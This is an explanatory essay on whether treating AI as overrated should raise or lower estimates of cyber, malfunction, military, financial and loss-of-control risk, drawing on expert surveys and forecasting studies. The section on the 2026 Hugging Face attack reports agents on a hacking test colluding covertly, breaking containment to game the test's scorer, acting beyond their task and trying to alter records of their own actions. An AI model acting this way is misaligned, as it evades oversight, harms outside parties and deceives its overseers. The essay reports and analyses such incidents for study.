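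Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI at each level would help with ransomware attacks on small firms, in which gangs encrypt a company's files, often steal copies, and demand money. The experts discussed their estimates with each other and then estimated again. For the other eight kinds of attack, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible ones. A computer then drew random values from the experts' ranges many thousands of times and recorded the damage each time.

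Without AI, the estimated cost of ransomware attacks on small firms is about $102 million a year. This assumes that ten gangs each attack 200 firms a year and succeed 6.4 percent of the time, at about $0.8 million per success. When Claude took the role of the experts, the most likely figure was $103 million with the best AI of 2025 and $196 million with the future AI. The most likely number of gangs rose from 10 without AI to 12 with the 2025 AI and 18 with the future AI.

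The $102 million comes from a single multiplication, while the other two figures are the most common results of many random draws, so the first two figures don't show that the AI of 2025 made no difference. A few draws with very high damage pull the average far above the most common result. With the best AI of 2025, one draw in twenty gave damage of more than $1.75 billion, and with the future AI, one in twenty gave more than $2.9 billion.

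A reader who expected criminals to have the future AI soon, but now expects them to remain limited to something like the 2025 version, should cut the most likely figure by almost half and the one-in-twenty figure by about 40 percent. Neither estimate falls to zero, or even clearly below the level without AI.

In seven of the nine models, the best AI of 2025 increased the expected damage, most of all for amateur phishing. In the other two, ransomware against large firms and espionage by leading states, expected damage fell. According to Murray and colleagues, this happened partly because Claude, as the simulated expert, predicted that AI tools would mislead and hinder skilled hackers. Claude also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which removed some of the very bad outcomes and lowered the average. The second reason is a quirk of the method, so the two decreases are weak evidence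 that AI makes anybody safer.

No single factor explained most of the increases, so lowering the estimate of one ability, such as writing malicious code, would remove only part of the uplift. AI might also bring in more attackers or help them choose richer victims.

For the one kind of attack that both judged, the human experts expected much larger increases than Claude did, in some cases more than ten times as large. None of the nine risk models includes what defenders might do in response, and all assume that criminals can get around an AI model's safeguards. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Their results are more useful for estimating the direction and rough size of a correction.

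### Malfunction and who knows the error rate

The formula for malfunction risk contains the people who use the system:

harm = decisions × share that nobody checks × error rate × damage per error

Suppose a welfare office uses software to make 10,000 decisions a year, and staff leave 80 percent of them unchecked (all figures here are invented). The seller claims an error rate of 2 percent. A researcher who accepts this claim expects 160 uncaught errors a year (10,000 × 0.8 × 0.02). If she then learns that the true rate is 8 percent, her estimate rises to 640. If each error costs somebody $500, her estimate of the yearly harm rises from $80,000 to $320,000.

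The office was making 640 errors all along. Her discovery makes the estimate more accurate, but it doesn't help any claimant until somebody tells the staff. If they then check more decisions, leaving only 30 percent unchecked, the number of errors falls to 240.

How much the risk estimate rises depends on who applies the discount. If only the researcher does, her estimate should be four times as high as before. If the staff do too, it should be one and a half times as high, at 240 errors instead of the 160 that the brochure implied. To get back to 160, the office would have to check 8,000 decisions a year instead of 2,000, leaving only 20 percent unchecked. An office that bought software to save on staff may not be willing to do that.

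These figures hold only if checks catch every error. If staff miss one error in ten, the 7,000 decisions they now check would add 56 errors to the 240. The office could also stop using the software, but the clerks who took over would make mistakes too.

### Adding the three together

Judging whether discounting hype raises or lowers the overall estimate of AI risk requires a common unit for different harms. Murray and colleagues measure cybercrime in dollars, though they acknowledge that attacks on critical infrastructure could also kill people. The usual solution is expected harm, the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000 lives counts as 10 deaths.

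Two imaginary readers, Ana and Ben, estimate each risk in units of expected harm and apply the corrections from the examples above. Both halve their estimates for loss of control, cut those for misuse by a quarter and multiply those for malfunction by four.

| Estimate | Loss of control | Misuse | Malfunction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, before the discount | 60 | 20 | 5 | 85 |
| Ana, after the discount | 30 | 15 | 20 | 65 |
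| Ben, before the discount | 6 | 20 | 5 | 31 |
| Ben, after the discount | 3 | 15 | 20 | 38 |
| Ben, if users also learn the truth | 3 | 15 | 7.5 | 25.5 |

Ana's total falls and Ben's rises, although they disagree only about their starting estimates for loss of control. With these figures for misuse and malfunction, the total falls if loss of control starts above 20 and rises if it starts below 20. But Ben's total rises only as long as users keep trusting the system too much. If users learn the true error rate and check more, malfunction rises from 5 to 7.5 instead of 20, and his total falls too.

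Critics who call extinction warnings hype usually put the risk of loss of control close to zero, as Ben does. By this arithmetic, concluding that AI is overrated should make them more worried about AI as a whole. People who find Hubinger's figure plausible are in Ana's position, so the same conclusion should reassure them.

If risk is measured in expected deaths, the effect of a lower capability estimate depends heavily on how likely extinction seemed to begin with. About eight billion people are alive, so lowering the chance of extinction from 6 percent to 3 percent removes 240 million expected deaths. No plausible increase in deaths from failing software could outweigh that. For someone who puts the chance at one in 100 million, extinction accounts for 80 expected deaths, and halving the chance removes 40. If she also raises her estimate of deaths from faulty medical software from 100 to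 400, her total rises by 260.

Many people will not want to add these numbers. A person might care more about a wrongly accused claimant than about a tiny probability of extinction, and multiplication can't settle whether she should. The probabilities are also very uncertain, so Wisakanto and colleagues recommend coarse bands for both the likelihood and the severity of a harm, each perhaps ten times as large as the one below. An estimate that fell from 6 to 3 percent would stay in the 1 to 10 percent band. An assessment using these bands is therefore better at showing a new danger than a moderate correction to an old one.

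### How distrust can raise the chance of a disaster

Someone who stops trusting the evidence may lower her best guess of what AI can do, but she also has less reason to be sure of that guess. This matters when the danger begins at a threshold, such as when an AI becomes good enough to guide an amateur through making a virus.

Suppose the threshold is 70 points on some scale, and the reader's best guess is that the current model is at 50. If her uncertainty follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, there is about a two-in-three chance that the true value is between 40 and 60. The threshold is 2 standard deviations above her best guess, so the chance that the model has passed it is 2.3 percent.

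Then she finds out that the company chose which tests to publish. She lowers her best guess to 45 and, because she is less sure of it, widens the standard deviation to 15. The threshold is now 25 points above her best guess, or 1.67 standard deviations, so the chance that the model has passed it is 4.8 percent. That is more than double the earlier 2.3 percent, even though her best guess fell by a tenth. The chance would have stayed at 2.3 percent if she had widened the standard deviation only to 12.5.

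The same thing can happen to a forecast. Suppose someone's best guess is that dangerously capable systems will arrive in 2045, with a standard deviation of five years. The chance that they arrive by 2036 is then about 4 percent. If she decides that the forecasts are unreliable, moves her best guess back to 2047 and doubles the standard deviation to ten years, the chance rises to about 14 percent, which gives her more reason to prepare for an early arrival.

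Distrust raises the chance of passing a threshold only if the threshold is well above the best guess. If the threshold were 40 points, distrust would have lowered the reader's estimate in the first example, from an 84 percent chance that the model had passed it to 63 percent. So distrust should make people less confident that the dangers they thought had probably arrived are here, and also less confident that more remote dangers have not arrived.

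A reader also needs a reason to think that the evidence could understate what models can do. If companies only ever exaggerate, discovering another exaggeration makes only low values more plausible. There is such a reason for hacking, because testers' own limits held down some scores and models improved faster than expected. The physical trial of whether mid-2025 models help novices in the laboratory mostly pointed toward lower capability, so she should widen her range mainly on the low side, at least for those models.

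The tests for loss of control are weak. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews studies of properties that could contribute to loss of control, and rates the studies on whether they measure what they claim to and whether their results would hold outside the experiment. It concludes that current and near-term models may have some of these properties, but that the evidence needs to be stronger and more consistent. It attributes the weak evidence to immature tests and says that this is not a finding of low risk. A sceptic can therefore cite the review to show that the danger is unproven, but not that it has been ruled out.

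Safety rules often set thresholds. Murray and colleagues, in their methodology paper, mention the American rule that failures which would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Someone applying such a rule can't rely on a best guess alone, because an aircraft with very little test data might break the rule even if its estimated failure rate is well below the limit.

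In the cybercrime models, the range of possible damage almost always widens as AI improves. A reader who concludes from good tests that AI is weaker than she thought should therefore lower her estimate of the damage and usually narrow its range. If she only distrusts the companies' tests, she should widen the range instead.

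## How much harm unreliable systems could do

Someone who concludes that AI is overrated should usually expect more harm from systems that don't work properly. This affects an estimate of catastrophic risk only if such systems can do very large harm. The documented victims so far are people like welfare claimants and hospital patients, who were badly harmed, but individually rather than in a single disaster.

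In September 1983, errors in a weak system could have led to nuclear war. The Soviet satellite warning system showed that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more, but it was detecting sunlight reflected off clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted that anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles and reported the warnings as a false alarm. The software was crude, but its warnings fed into a decision about nuclear weapons, and Petrov had only minutes to check them.

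### Weapons and targets

Petrov's satellites fit Marcus's argument that access matters more than intelligence. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who specializes in safety-critical systems, applies similar reasoning to today's armies. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), she and her colleagues argue that policymakers worry too much about whether AI could help somebody build a biological or nuclear weapon. Meanwhile armies already use it to sift intelligence, watch people and choose targets.

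In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaif argues that military AI's reputation rests on promises because it has no equivalent of a nuclear test, which shows everyone what the weapon does. She also argues that armies have used undertested systems to recommend targets despite evidence of how those systems fail. Her main example is Israel's use of the systems Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, which she says contributed to the heavy civilian death toll in Gaza.

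*+972 Magazine* reported in April 2024 that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to rate how likely people in Gaza were to be militants. Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, that the army knew about 10 percent of its identifications were wrong, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving it. If the error rate held for the whole list, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

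If the officers are right, unreliable software can endanger thousands of people. But their account is weaker evidence that hype was to blame, because the army apparently knew the error rate and accepted it. More honest advertising would not have changed much, though longer checks or a lower tolerance for mistakes might have.

Armies that use unreliable AI should also be compared with armies that don't use AI, which kill civilians by mistake too. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) cites a study by the Centre for Naval Analysis of more than 2,000 incidents of civilian harm. The Centre's analysts identified four uses of AI that could reduce such harm, including warning soldiers that civilians have moved into the target area. An unreliable warning system does less damage than an unreliable system that picks targets, because when it misses civilians, soldiers are about as likely to notice them as they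 would be without it, as long as they keep looking for themselves.

These cases involve thousands of deaths. A targeting error would probably have to start or widen a war between major powers to kill millions. Marcus fears this, and the Petrov incident shows that it isn't absurd, but nobody has good evidence on how likely it is.

### Many users of one model

A mediocre system can also do great harm if everyone uses it. Suppose 100 hospitals each use a different program to set drug doses, and each program has a 1 percent chance of failing badly in any month. On average one hospital a month has a crisis, and it can send patients to its neighbors. The chance that ten or more fail in the same month is less than one in ten million.

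If all 100 hospitals use the same program, the average is still one failure per month. But the hospitals all fail at once, about every eight years, so none can help the others. Looking only at average failure rates would miss this difference.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes this point about institutions that come to depend on shared models. It adds that even a limited system can be hard to control if it is connected to enough important decisions.

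Failures in ordinary software have already caused widespread harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. The insurance company Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand.

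When many organizations use the same language model, its errors might be harder to notice than a crash. If a thousand lenders use a model that wrongly rejects a certain kind of applicant, they will all reject the same people, and each rejection will seem to confirm the others.

Even a very bad shared failure would probably be far from extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a harm catastrophic only if it reaches about 10 percent of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and existential only if humanity could never fully recover. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in many places and circumstances, so anyone arguing that a harm would cause extinction also has to show why rescue, adaptation and rebuilding would all fail. Unreliable software alone can't easily account for that, though a war it helped to start might do more.

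### A crash when investors change their minds

Matthew Scherer, a fellow at the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, argues in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse* that a crisis is likely and will come from people overestimating AI. He complains that even critics of the industry share its assumptions. A report from Bernie Sanders warned that AI could replace up to 97 million jobs, a figure based mainly on ChatGPT's analysis of job descriptions.

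Scherer writes that the eight most valuable American companies are all technology companies heavily exposed to AI, and that they make up nearly 40 percent of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Big technology companies expected to spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025. They are borrowing a growing share of this money, some of it from private lenders that regulators barely supervise.

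Many data center loans fall due within a few years, so a crash could happen even if AI doesn't fail. A company that borrows $10 billion due in 2029, and expects its customers to arrive by 2028, will have trouble repaying the loan if they arrive in 2032, even if it was right about the technology.

Financial officials have raised the same possibility. In October 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased and that the share prices of technology companies focused on AI looked stretched. That month Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, said the AI boom could end like the dot-com boom of the 1990s. He thought a wider financial crisis was less likely, because companies weren't paying for the boom with debt. If borrowing has grown as much as Scherer says, there is less reason to accept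 that reassurance now than when Gourinchas gave it.

Scherer's case against the technology itself is weaker. He says that language models can't tell what is true, that their errors can't be fixed, and that AI has brought no measurable gain in productivity. Some studies of programmers, however, have found large gains. The argument about loans works even if he is wrong on all three points, since it depends only on investors expecting too much too soon.

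Faulty software in a welfare office does less harm once the staff know how often it makes mistakes. But when investors learn that AI is overrated, they sell their shares, and that does the damage. It would be safer for them to learn it early, while companies owe less. So a reader who decides that AI is overrated has reason to raise her estimate of the risk of a crash, and to raise it further if few other people agree yet.

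Millions of people could lose their jobs or savings in a financial crash. A crash would also leave AI labs with less money to train new models, so it would probably lower the risk of losing control of a superintelligence in the next few years.

### The attack on Hugging Face

People have cited the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as proof both that AI is dangerously powerful and that OpenAI is careless.

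The best independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 26, 2026). Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. They report that the company had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

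The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Some of the test's problems were impossible to solve because of mistakes its makers hadn't noticed, and agents that got stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. In their written reasoning, they assumed the scorer would check how they had reached their answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have passed with an answer they already had.

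One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident "a major warning shot" and thinks there may not be another.

*The AI apocalypse is a marketing trick*, in the Indian Express, takes the opposite view. The writer, who works on AI policy at the Indian Institute of Technology in Bombay, blames the test's "ill-defined guardrails". The writer also argues that words like "agents" and "messages" exaggerate what the programs can do and hide the real problem, an industry that needs to justify enormous investments.

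Many security experts also blamed people. Origo's *Emberi hiba okozhatta a mesterséges intelligencia szokatlan kibertámadását* (2026), citing TechCrunch interviews, reports that the researcher Martin Boone said a sealed test environment should have no physical connection to the internet. Dan Guido, who founded the security company Trail of Bits, said that containment failed while the safety protections were switched off. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, concludes that the agents followed a logical path to an outside server because OpenAI had not properly restricted them.

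These criticisms explain how the agents got out, but they are much less informative about what the agents could do once they were out. The agents could be dangerous even if careless security let them escape. METR's findings support the view that they were capable. Working together, they achieved things that none of them could have managed alone, and many joined the attack even though they recognized in their reasoning that it was outside their task. Even John Thickstun, a Cornell computer scientist who calls the story mainly public relations in Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*, grants that language models are getting good at finding security flaws.

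He adds that defenders can use the same ability to protect their systems. But this was difficult in July, when Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to analyze the attack because the safety filters on OpenAI's and Anthropic's public models got in the way, according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*.

METR's findings do not support the most frightening accounts of the attack. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote of "secret AI civilizations" that rose and fell inside OpenAI. Marcus (2026) objects to such language in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* and quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who accepts that the agents did "unexpectedly bad things" and that testing has to improve. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the investigation that the agents tried to alter records of their own actions but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive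 people.

The investigation can't settle whether the engineering was poor, because OpenAI's agreement with the investigators left the effectiveness of its safeguards out of scope. OpenAI also chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They relied on AI agents, which they say are often unreliable, to read most of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. They also acknowledge that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

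Who gets the blame matters regardless of who is right about the engineering. The media researcher Johannes Klingebiel told Straight Arrow that calling the model "rogue" moves the blame from the company to its product. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn that investigators who focus on the model's behavior may end up building OpenAI's defense. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are investigating the incident.

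The attack is a poor example of a weak system doing great harm, because the agents were good at hacking and Hugging Face contained the breach. But the Indian Express's reading doesn't justify a lower estimate of risk. Companies will probably keep making mistakes when they set up tests, and those mistakes will do more harm as the models they test get better at hacking.

### Where experts rank unreliability

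Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 AI risks. One was "lack of capability or robustness", the risk that systems fail to perform reliably under varying conditions, with serious consequences in critical uses.

The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. Experts rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and human rights.

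The five risks with the highest average severity, if nobody takes extra precautions, were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Lack of capability or robustness was not among them, nor was it among the five risks that experts most often put in their top three concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks led that second list, chosen by 26.8 percent of experts. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th for severity but 8th for concern.

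These experts don't see unreliable AI as the biggest danger, but they gave each of the 24 risks, including this one, more than a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if organizations take sensible precautions.

The ranking also depends on how the researchers divided up the risks. Their "false information" category covers AI that accidentally gives people wrong information, which is a reliability failure. Its average severity was 3.44 out of 5, just below the top score of 3.49. Their description of competition between developers includes the release of "unsafe and error-prone systems". Experts who worry about a hospital chatbot giving bad advice could count that as false information, overreliance or lack of robustness, which would split their votes among the three. None of the 24 categories covers a financial crash caused by overinvestment in AI.

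The probabilities are likely too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts specialize in AI risk and have no record as forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. The threshold for a catastrophe is also uneven. Losses of $100 billion are about 18 times Parametrix's estimate of losses from the CrowdStrike failure, whereas no software failure has come close to killing a million people.

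### Whether people correct failures in time

The main argument against worrying about weak systems is that people can see them fail, whereas a superintelligence that hid its intentions would give no warning. When a program gives bad advice, customers complain, its maker is embarrassed, and somebody fixes it or turns it off long before anyone connects it to a power grid.

The most dangerous program may be one that is nearly good enough, because trials before purchase work well only for catching very unreliable systems. If a program is wrong once in 20 cases, a trial of 100 cases has a 99 percent chance of revealing at least one mistake. If it is wrong once in 10,000 cases, a trial of 1,000 cases will reveal no mistakes about nine times in ten. Buyers will therefore tend to reject the worst systems and install the ones that fail rarely. Once a system with that lower error rate makes a million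 decisions a day, it is wrong 100 times a day, and by then the people who used to check the decisions may have moved to other jobs.

Secrecy also prevents errors from being corrected. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that the rush to adapt large AI models for military use encourages armies to deploy them too early, especially in classified settings. A bank's customers notice if their money disappears, but an army may never learn whether a person it killed was a militant, and outsiders can't see its records.

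Small failures sometimes precede a large one without preventing it. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI has said that its agents used unauthorized message boards during training as early as May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. During the test, agents began communicating on July 8 and were attacking another company by July 11, which left little time to notice and respond.

Even after a failure becomes public, people may fix the wrong thing. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to find out whether such incidents can be traced to particular training runs, and whether a company's planned remedies would address the cause. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. A company could close the gap in its test environment much sooner, but the model might still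 look for other gaps.

Failures are easiest to correct when people can go back to what they did before. Some hospitals hit by the CrowdStrike update used paper records for a day or two. A hospital that has let software set its drug doses for ten years could find it much harder to go back, because the staff who knew how to set them by hand may have retired.

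## Whether forecasters who expect less capability also expect less risk

People who lower their estimate of what AI will be able to do should usually lower their estimate of loss-of-control risk too. But differences in expected capability may not explain why people disagree about the risk. Two homeowners might both put the chance of a storm tonight at 90 percent, while one expects to lose her roof and the other expects his to hold. Both would worry less if the storm turned out to sea, but their storm forecasts don't explain why they expect different damage.

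To find out whether AI forecasters resemble the homeowners, researchers need to ask the same people about both capability and catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, did this in spring 2023.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried researchers

The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find evidence that would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) that the Institute recruited eleven sceptics who had earlier put the chance of extinction by AI this century below 1 percent. Nine of them were superforecasters, people with proven forecasting records. The other eleven participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and the Institute expected them to put the chance above 10 percent.

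The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. A catastrophe counted as existential if it caused either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the participants argued on an online forum and met in pairs to summarize each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

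The estimates changed very little. The sceptics' median rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because of how governments and the public were responding to AI, which had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Each side could describe the other's case well, so the disagreement probably wasn't due to misunderstanding.

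The two groups also agreed about how capable AI would become. The researchers defined powerful AI as a system that outperforms people at the mental work in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. The median sceptic put the chance of such a system arriving by 2100 at 90 percent, and the median concerned participant put it at 88 percent. Dividing each group's final risk estimate by these figures gives the chance of catastrophe if powerful AI arrives, which is about 0.13 percent for the sceptics and 23 percent for the concerned. These figures are rough, because the median person on one question may not be the median person on another. Even so, the sceptics' low risk estimates clearly didn't come from doubting that powerful AI would arrive.

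### The question that closed 5 percent of the gap

The researchers then looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change somebody's estimate. Staff and participants suggested about 250 ideas. Every two weeks the staff turned the best eleven or so into forecasting questions, and participants spent about ten minutes on each. The staff then developed the most promising of these 33 questions into four longer ones, which took participants about an hour each. Participants estimated how likely each event was, and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened.

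One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. The median sceptic gave this a 1 percent chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25 percent.

To measure how much the answer would narrow the disagreement, the researchers paired every sceptic with every concerned participant, making 121 pairs. In the median pair, the two people's risk estimates were 22.7 percentage points apart. They could expect the answer to reduce that gap to about 21.5 points, or by about 5 percent. Most of the reduction would come from the concerned person, who would put the risk at 30.5 percent if testers found these abilities and 19.4 percent if they didn't. The sceptic would stay at about 0.2 percent either way.

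Questions about ordinary capabilities were even less useful. The sceptics were more confident than the concerned group that AI would reach a coding milestone (70 percent against 65) and solve new mathematical problems (20 percent against 10). By the researchers' measure, the median sceptic would have learned nothing about the risk from either achievement. The median person in both groups would have learned nothing about it from faster economic growth in the United States by 2030.

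The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds, meaning other superforecasters for the sceptics and five well-known alignment researchers for the concerned group. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably assumed that people they trust would change their minds only for a good reason, rather than planning to follow the crowd.

### What the two groups still disagreed about

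Rosenberg and colleagues trace the remaining disagreement to four things: how long it will take AI to far surpass people in every relevant field, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. Only the first is mainly about capability, and the groups disagreed widely on timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

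That difference of 405 years isn't purely about what AI can do. The sceptics expected robots to lag behind software and some important tasks to keep needing people. They also thought powerful AI might exist but not be widely used, because of its cost or because people decided against it. The median sceptic gave this a 20 percent chance, compared with 4 percent for the concerned group.

Timing explains more of the disagreement about a wider set of harms. The researchers also asked about extinction together with outcomes such as the loss of half the population or a collapse in human well-being. The concerned group put the chance of at least one of these by 2100 at 35 percent, and the sceptics put it at 7.6 percent. Over the next thousand years, the figures were 40 and 30 percent. The two groups therefore gave similar long-run estimates, but the sceptics placed most of the risk after 2100.

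Some of the disagreement came from assumptions unrelated to AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned group started from the extinctions of large mammals after humans reached their continents. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2025), published in *Risk Analysis*, is a later version of the study.

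### Who forecast AI progress better

The sceptics came from an earlier and larger project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part, and that the tournament was designed to reward both accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations. The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent.

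By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and four of those 38 were about well-known AI tests. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports the results. The percentages below are the probabilities each group had given to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
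|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters' median forecast for the Olympiad gold medal was 2035, and the experts' was 2030.

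The superforecasters expected less from AI than the experts did, and they also expected less risk, which is consistent with risk estimates following capability estimates. But their lower expectations of AI were less accurate, so a reader in 2022 who discounted the experts' forecasts as hype would have moved further from the truth.

The experts' better record on AI doesn't show that they were right about extinction. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were too optimistic about green technology. Individual forecasters in either group did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change. The Forecasting Research Institute also compared each person's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks and found correlations close to zero, none statistically significant.

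That finding is about accuracy, so it doesn't show that expectations of AI progress are unrelated to fear of AI. The accuracy scores cover subjects such as nuclear weapons and the price of hydrogen as well as AI, so someone can score well overall while being badly wrong about language models.

### Timelines in 2026

The Institute now runs a regular panel of experts and superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that the median expert sees an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. To count as AGI, the AI would have to be better than 90 percent of professionals in every occupation that is mainly non-physical.

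Superforecasters now seem to expect AGI about as soon as the experts do. In the 2022 tournament, they gave a 1 percent chance that Nick Bostrom would confirm the existence of AGI by 2030, while the experts gave 9 percent. The definitions of AGI differ between the earlier and newer forecasts, and the people may too, so this is only a rough sign that the gap in timelines has closed. If risk estimates follow capability estimates, the superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk should have risen a good deal since 2022. Testing this would require new risk estimates from the tournament's participants.

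### What a correlation would show

Suppose a survey found that forecasters who expect less capable AI also expect less risk. Most obviously, they might have based their risk estimates on their capability estimates. Or people who trust theoretical arguments might be more likely to believe both that AI will advance quickly and that it will escape control. Or people who are already frightened might follow AI news more closely and notice more progress. Correcting someone's view of capability would also change her view of the risk only if the first explanation is right.

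*Why They Disagree*, a working paper on arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts people's premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. A premise about how well a model writes code is factual, while a premise about whether a system that writes code very well would resist being switched off is causal. A survey that collects only a date and a probability can't separate the two kinds of premise.

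A survey might also find no correlation even if everyone in it thinks capability affects risk. Participants in the adversarial collaboration considered how their estimates of the risk would change if AI brought "transformative" growth, meaning that the world economy grew by more than 15 percent in some year before 2070. Ten of the 22 said their estimate would rise, eight said it would fall, and four said it would stay the same. Some thought such growth would show that AI is dangerously powerful, while others thought it would show that people can control powerful AI. Averaged together, these reactions would largely cancel out.

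It is therefore better to ask people what they would believe if something happened, as Rosenberg and colleagues did, than to rely on a correlation. It would be better still to follow the same people for years and see whether their risk estimates change when their timelines change.

### Small groups and changeable answers

With eleven people on each side, one person can shift a median, and Rosenberg and colleagues say that many of their questions can't be reliably ranked against one another. The Institute also chose people because they disagreed, which makes the gap look larger than it is among forecasters in general. The sceptical and concerned groups' estimates ended up about 170 times apart, whereas those of the tournament's superforecasters and AI experts were about eight times apart on extinction. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended or approved the concerned experts.

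Participants' answers could change a great deal with a little more thought. The researchers asked them how likely they would consider existential catastrophe if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. After about ten minutes, the median answer among concerned participants was 37 percent. After about an hour, their median was 17 percent, below their starting estimate, and individual answers ranged from 6 to 90 percent.

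Estimates also depend on the definition of catastrophe. Someone who expects AI to take power permanently but leave billions of people alive would have to answer "no" to the study's main question, although Carlsmith would call that an existential catastrophe. One participant in the concerned group lowered his estimate partly for this reason. The two groups still disagreed widely about a less extreme outcome, the death of more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, which the sceptics put at 1 percent and the concerned at 32 percent.

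The wording of a question can matter even more than who answers it. In a survey published in 2023, the Institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5 percent when they answered as a percentage. When they answered as "1 in X" and saw examples of rare events such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. This is a good reason to distrust the level of any such estimate, but a weaker reason to distrust the gap between two groups who answered the same question after weeks of discussion.

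Timeline forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In Grace and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. They gave the same chance that machines could fully automate every occupation by 2116, although an occupation is arguably just a set of tasks.

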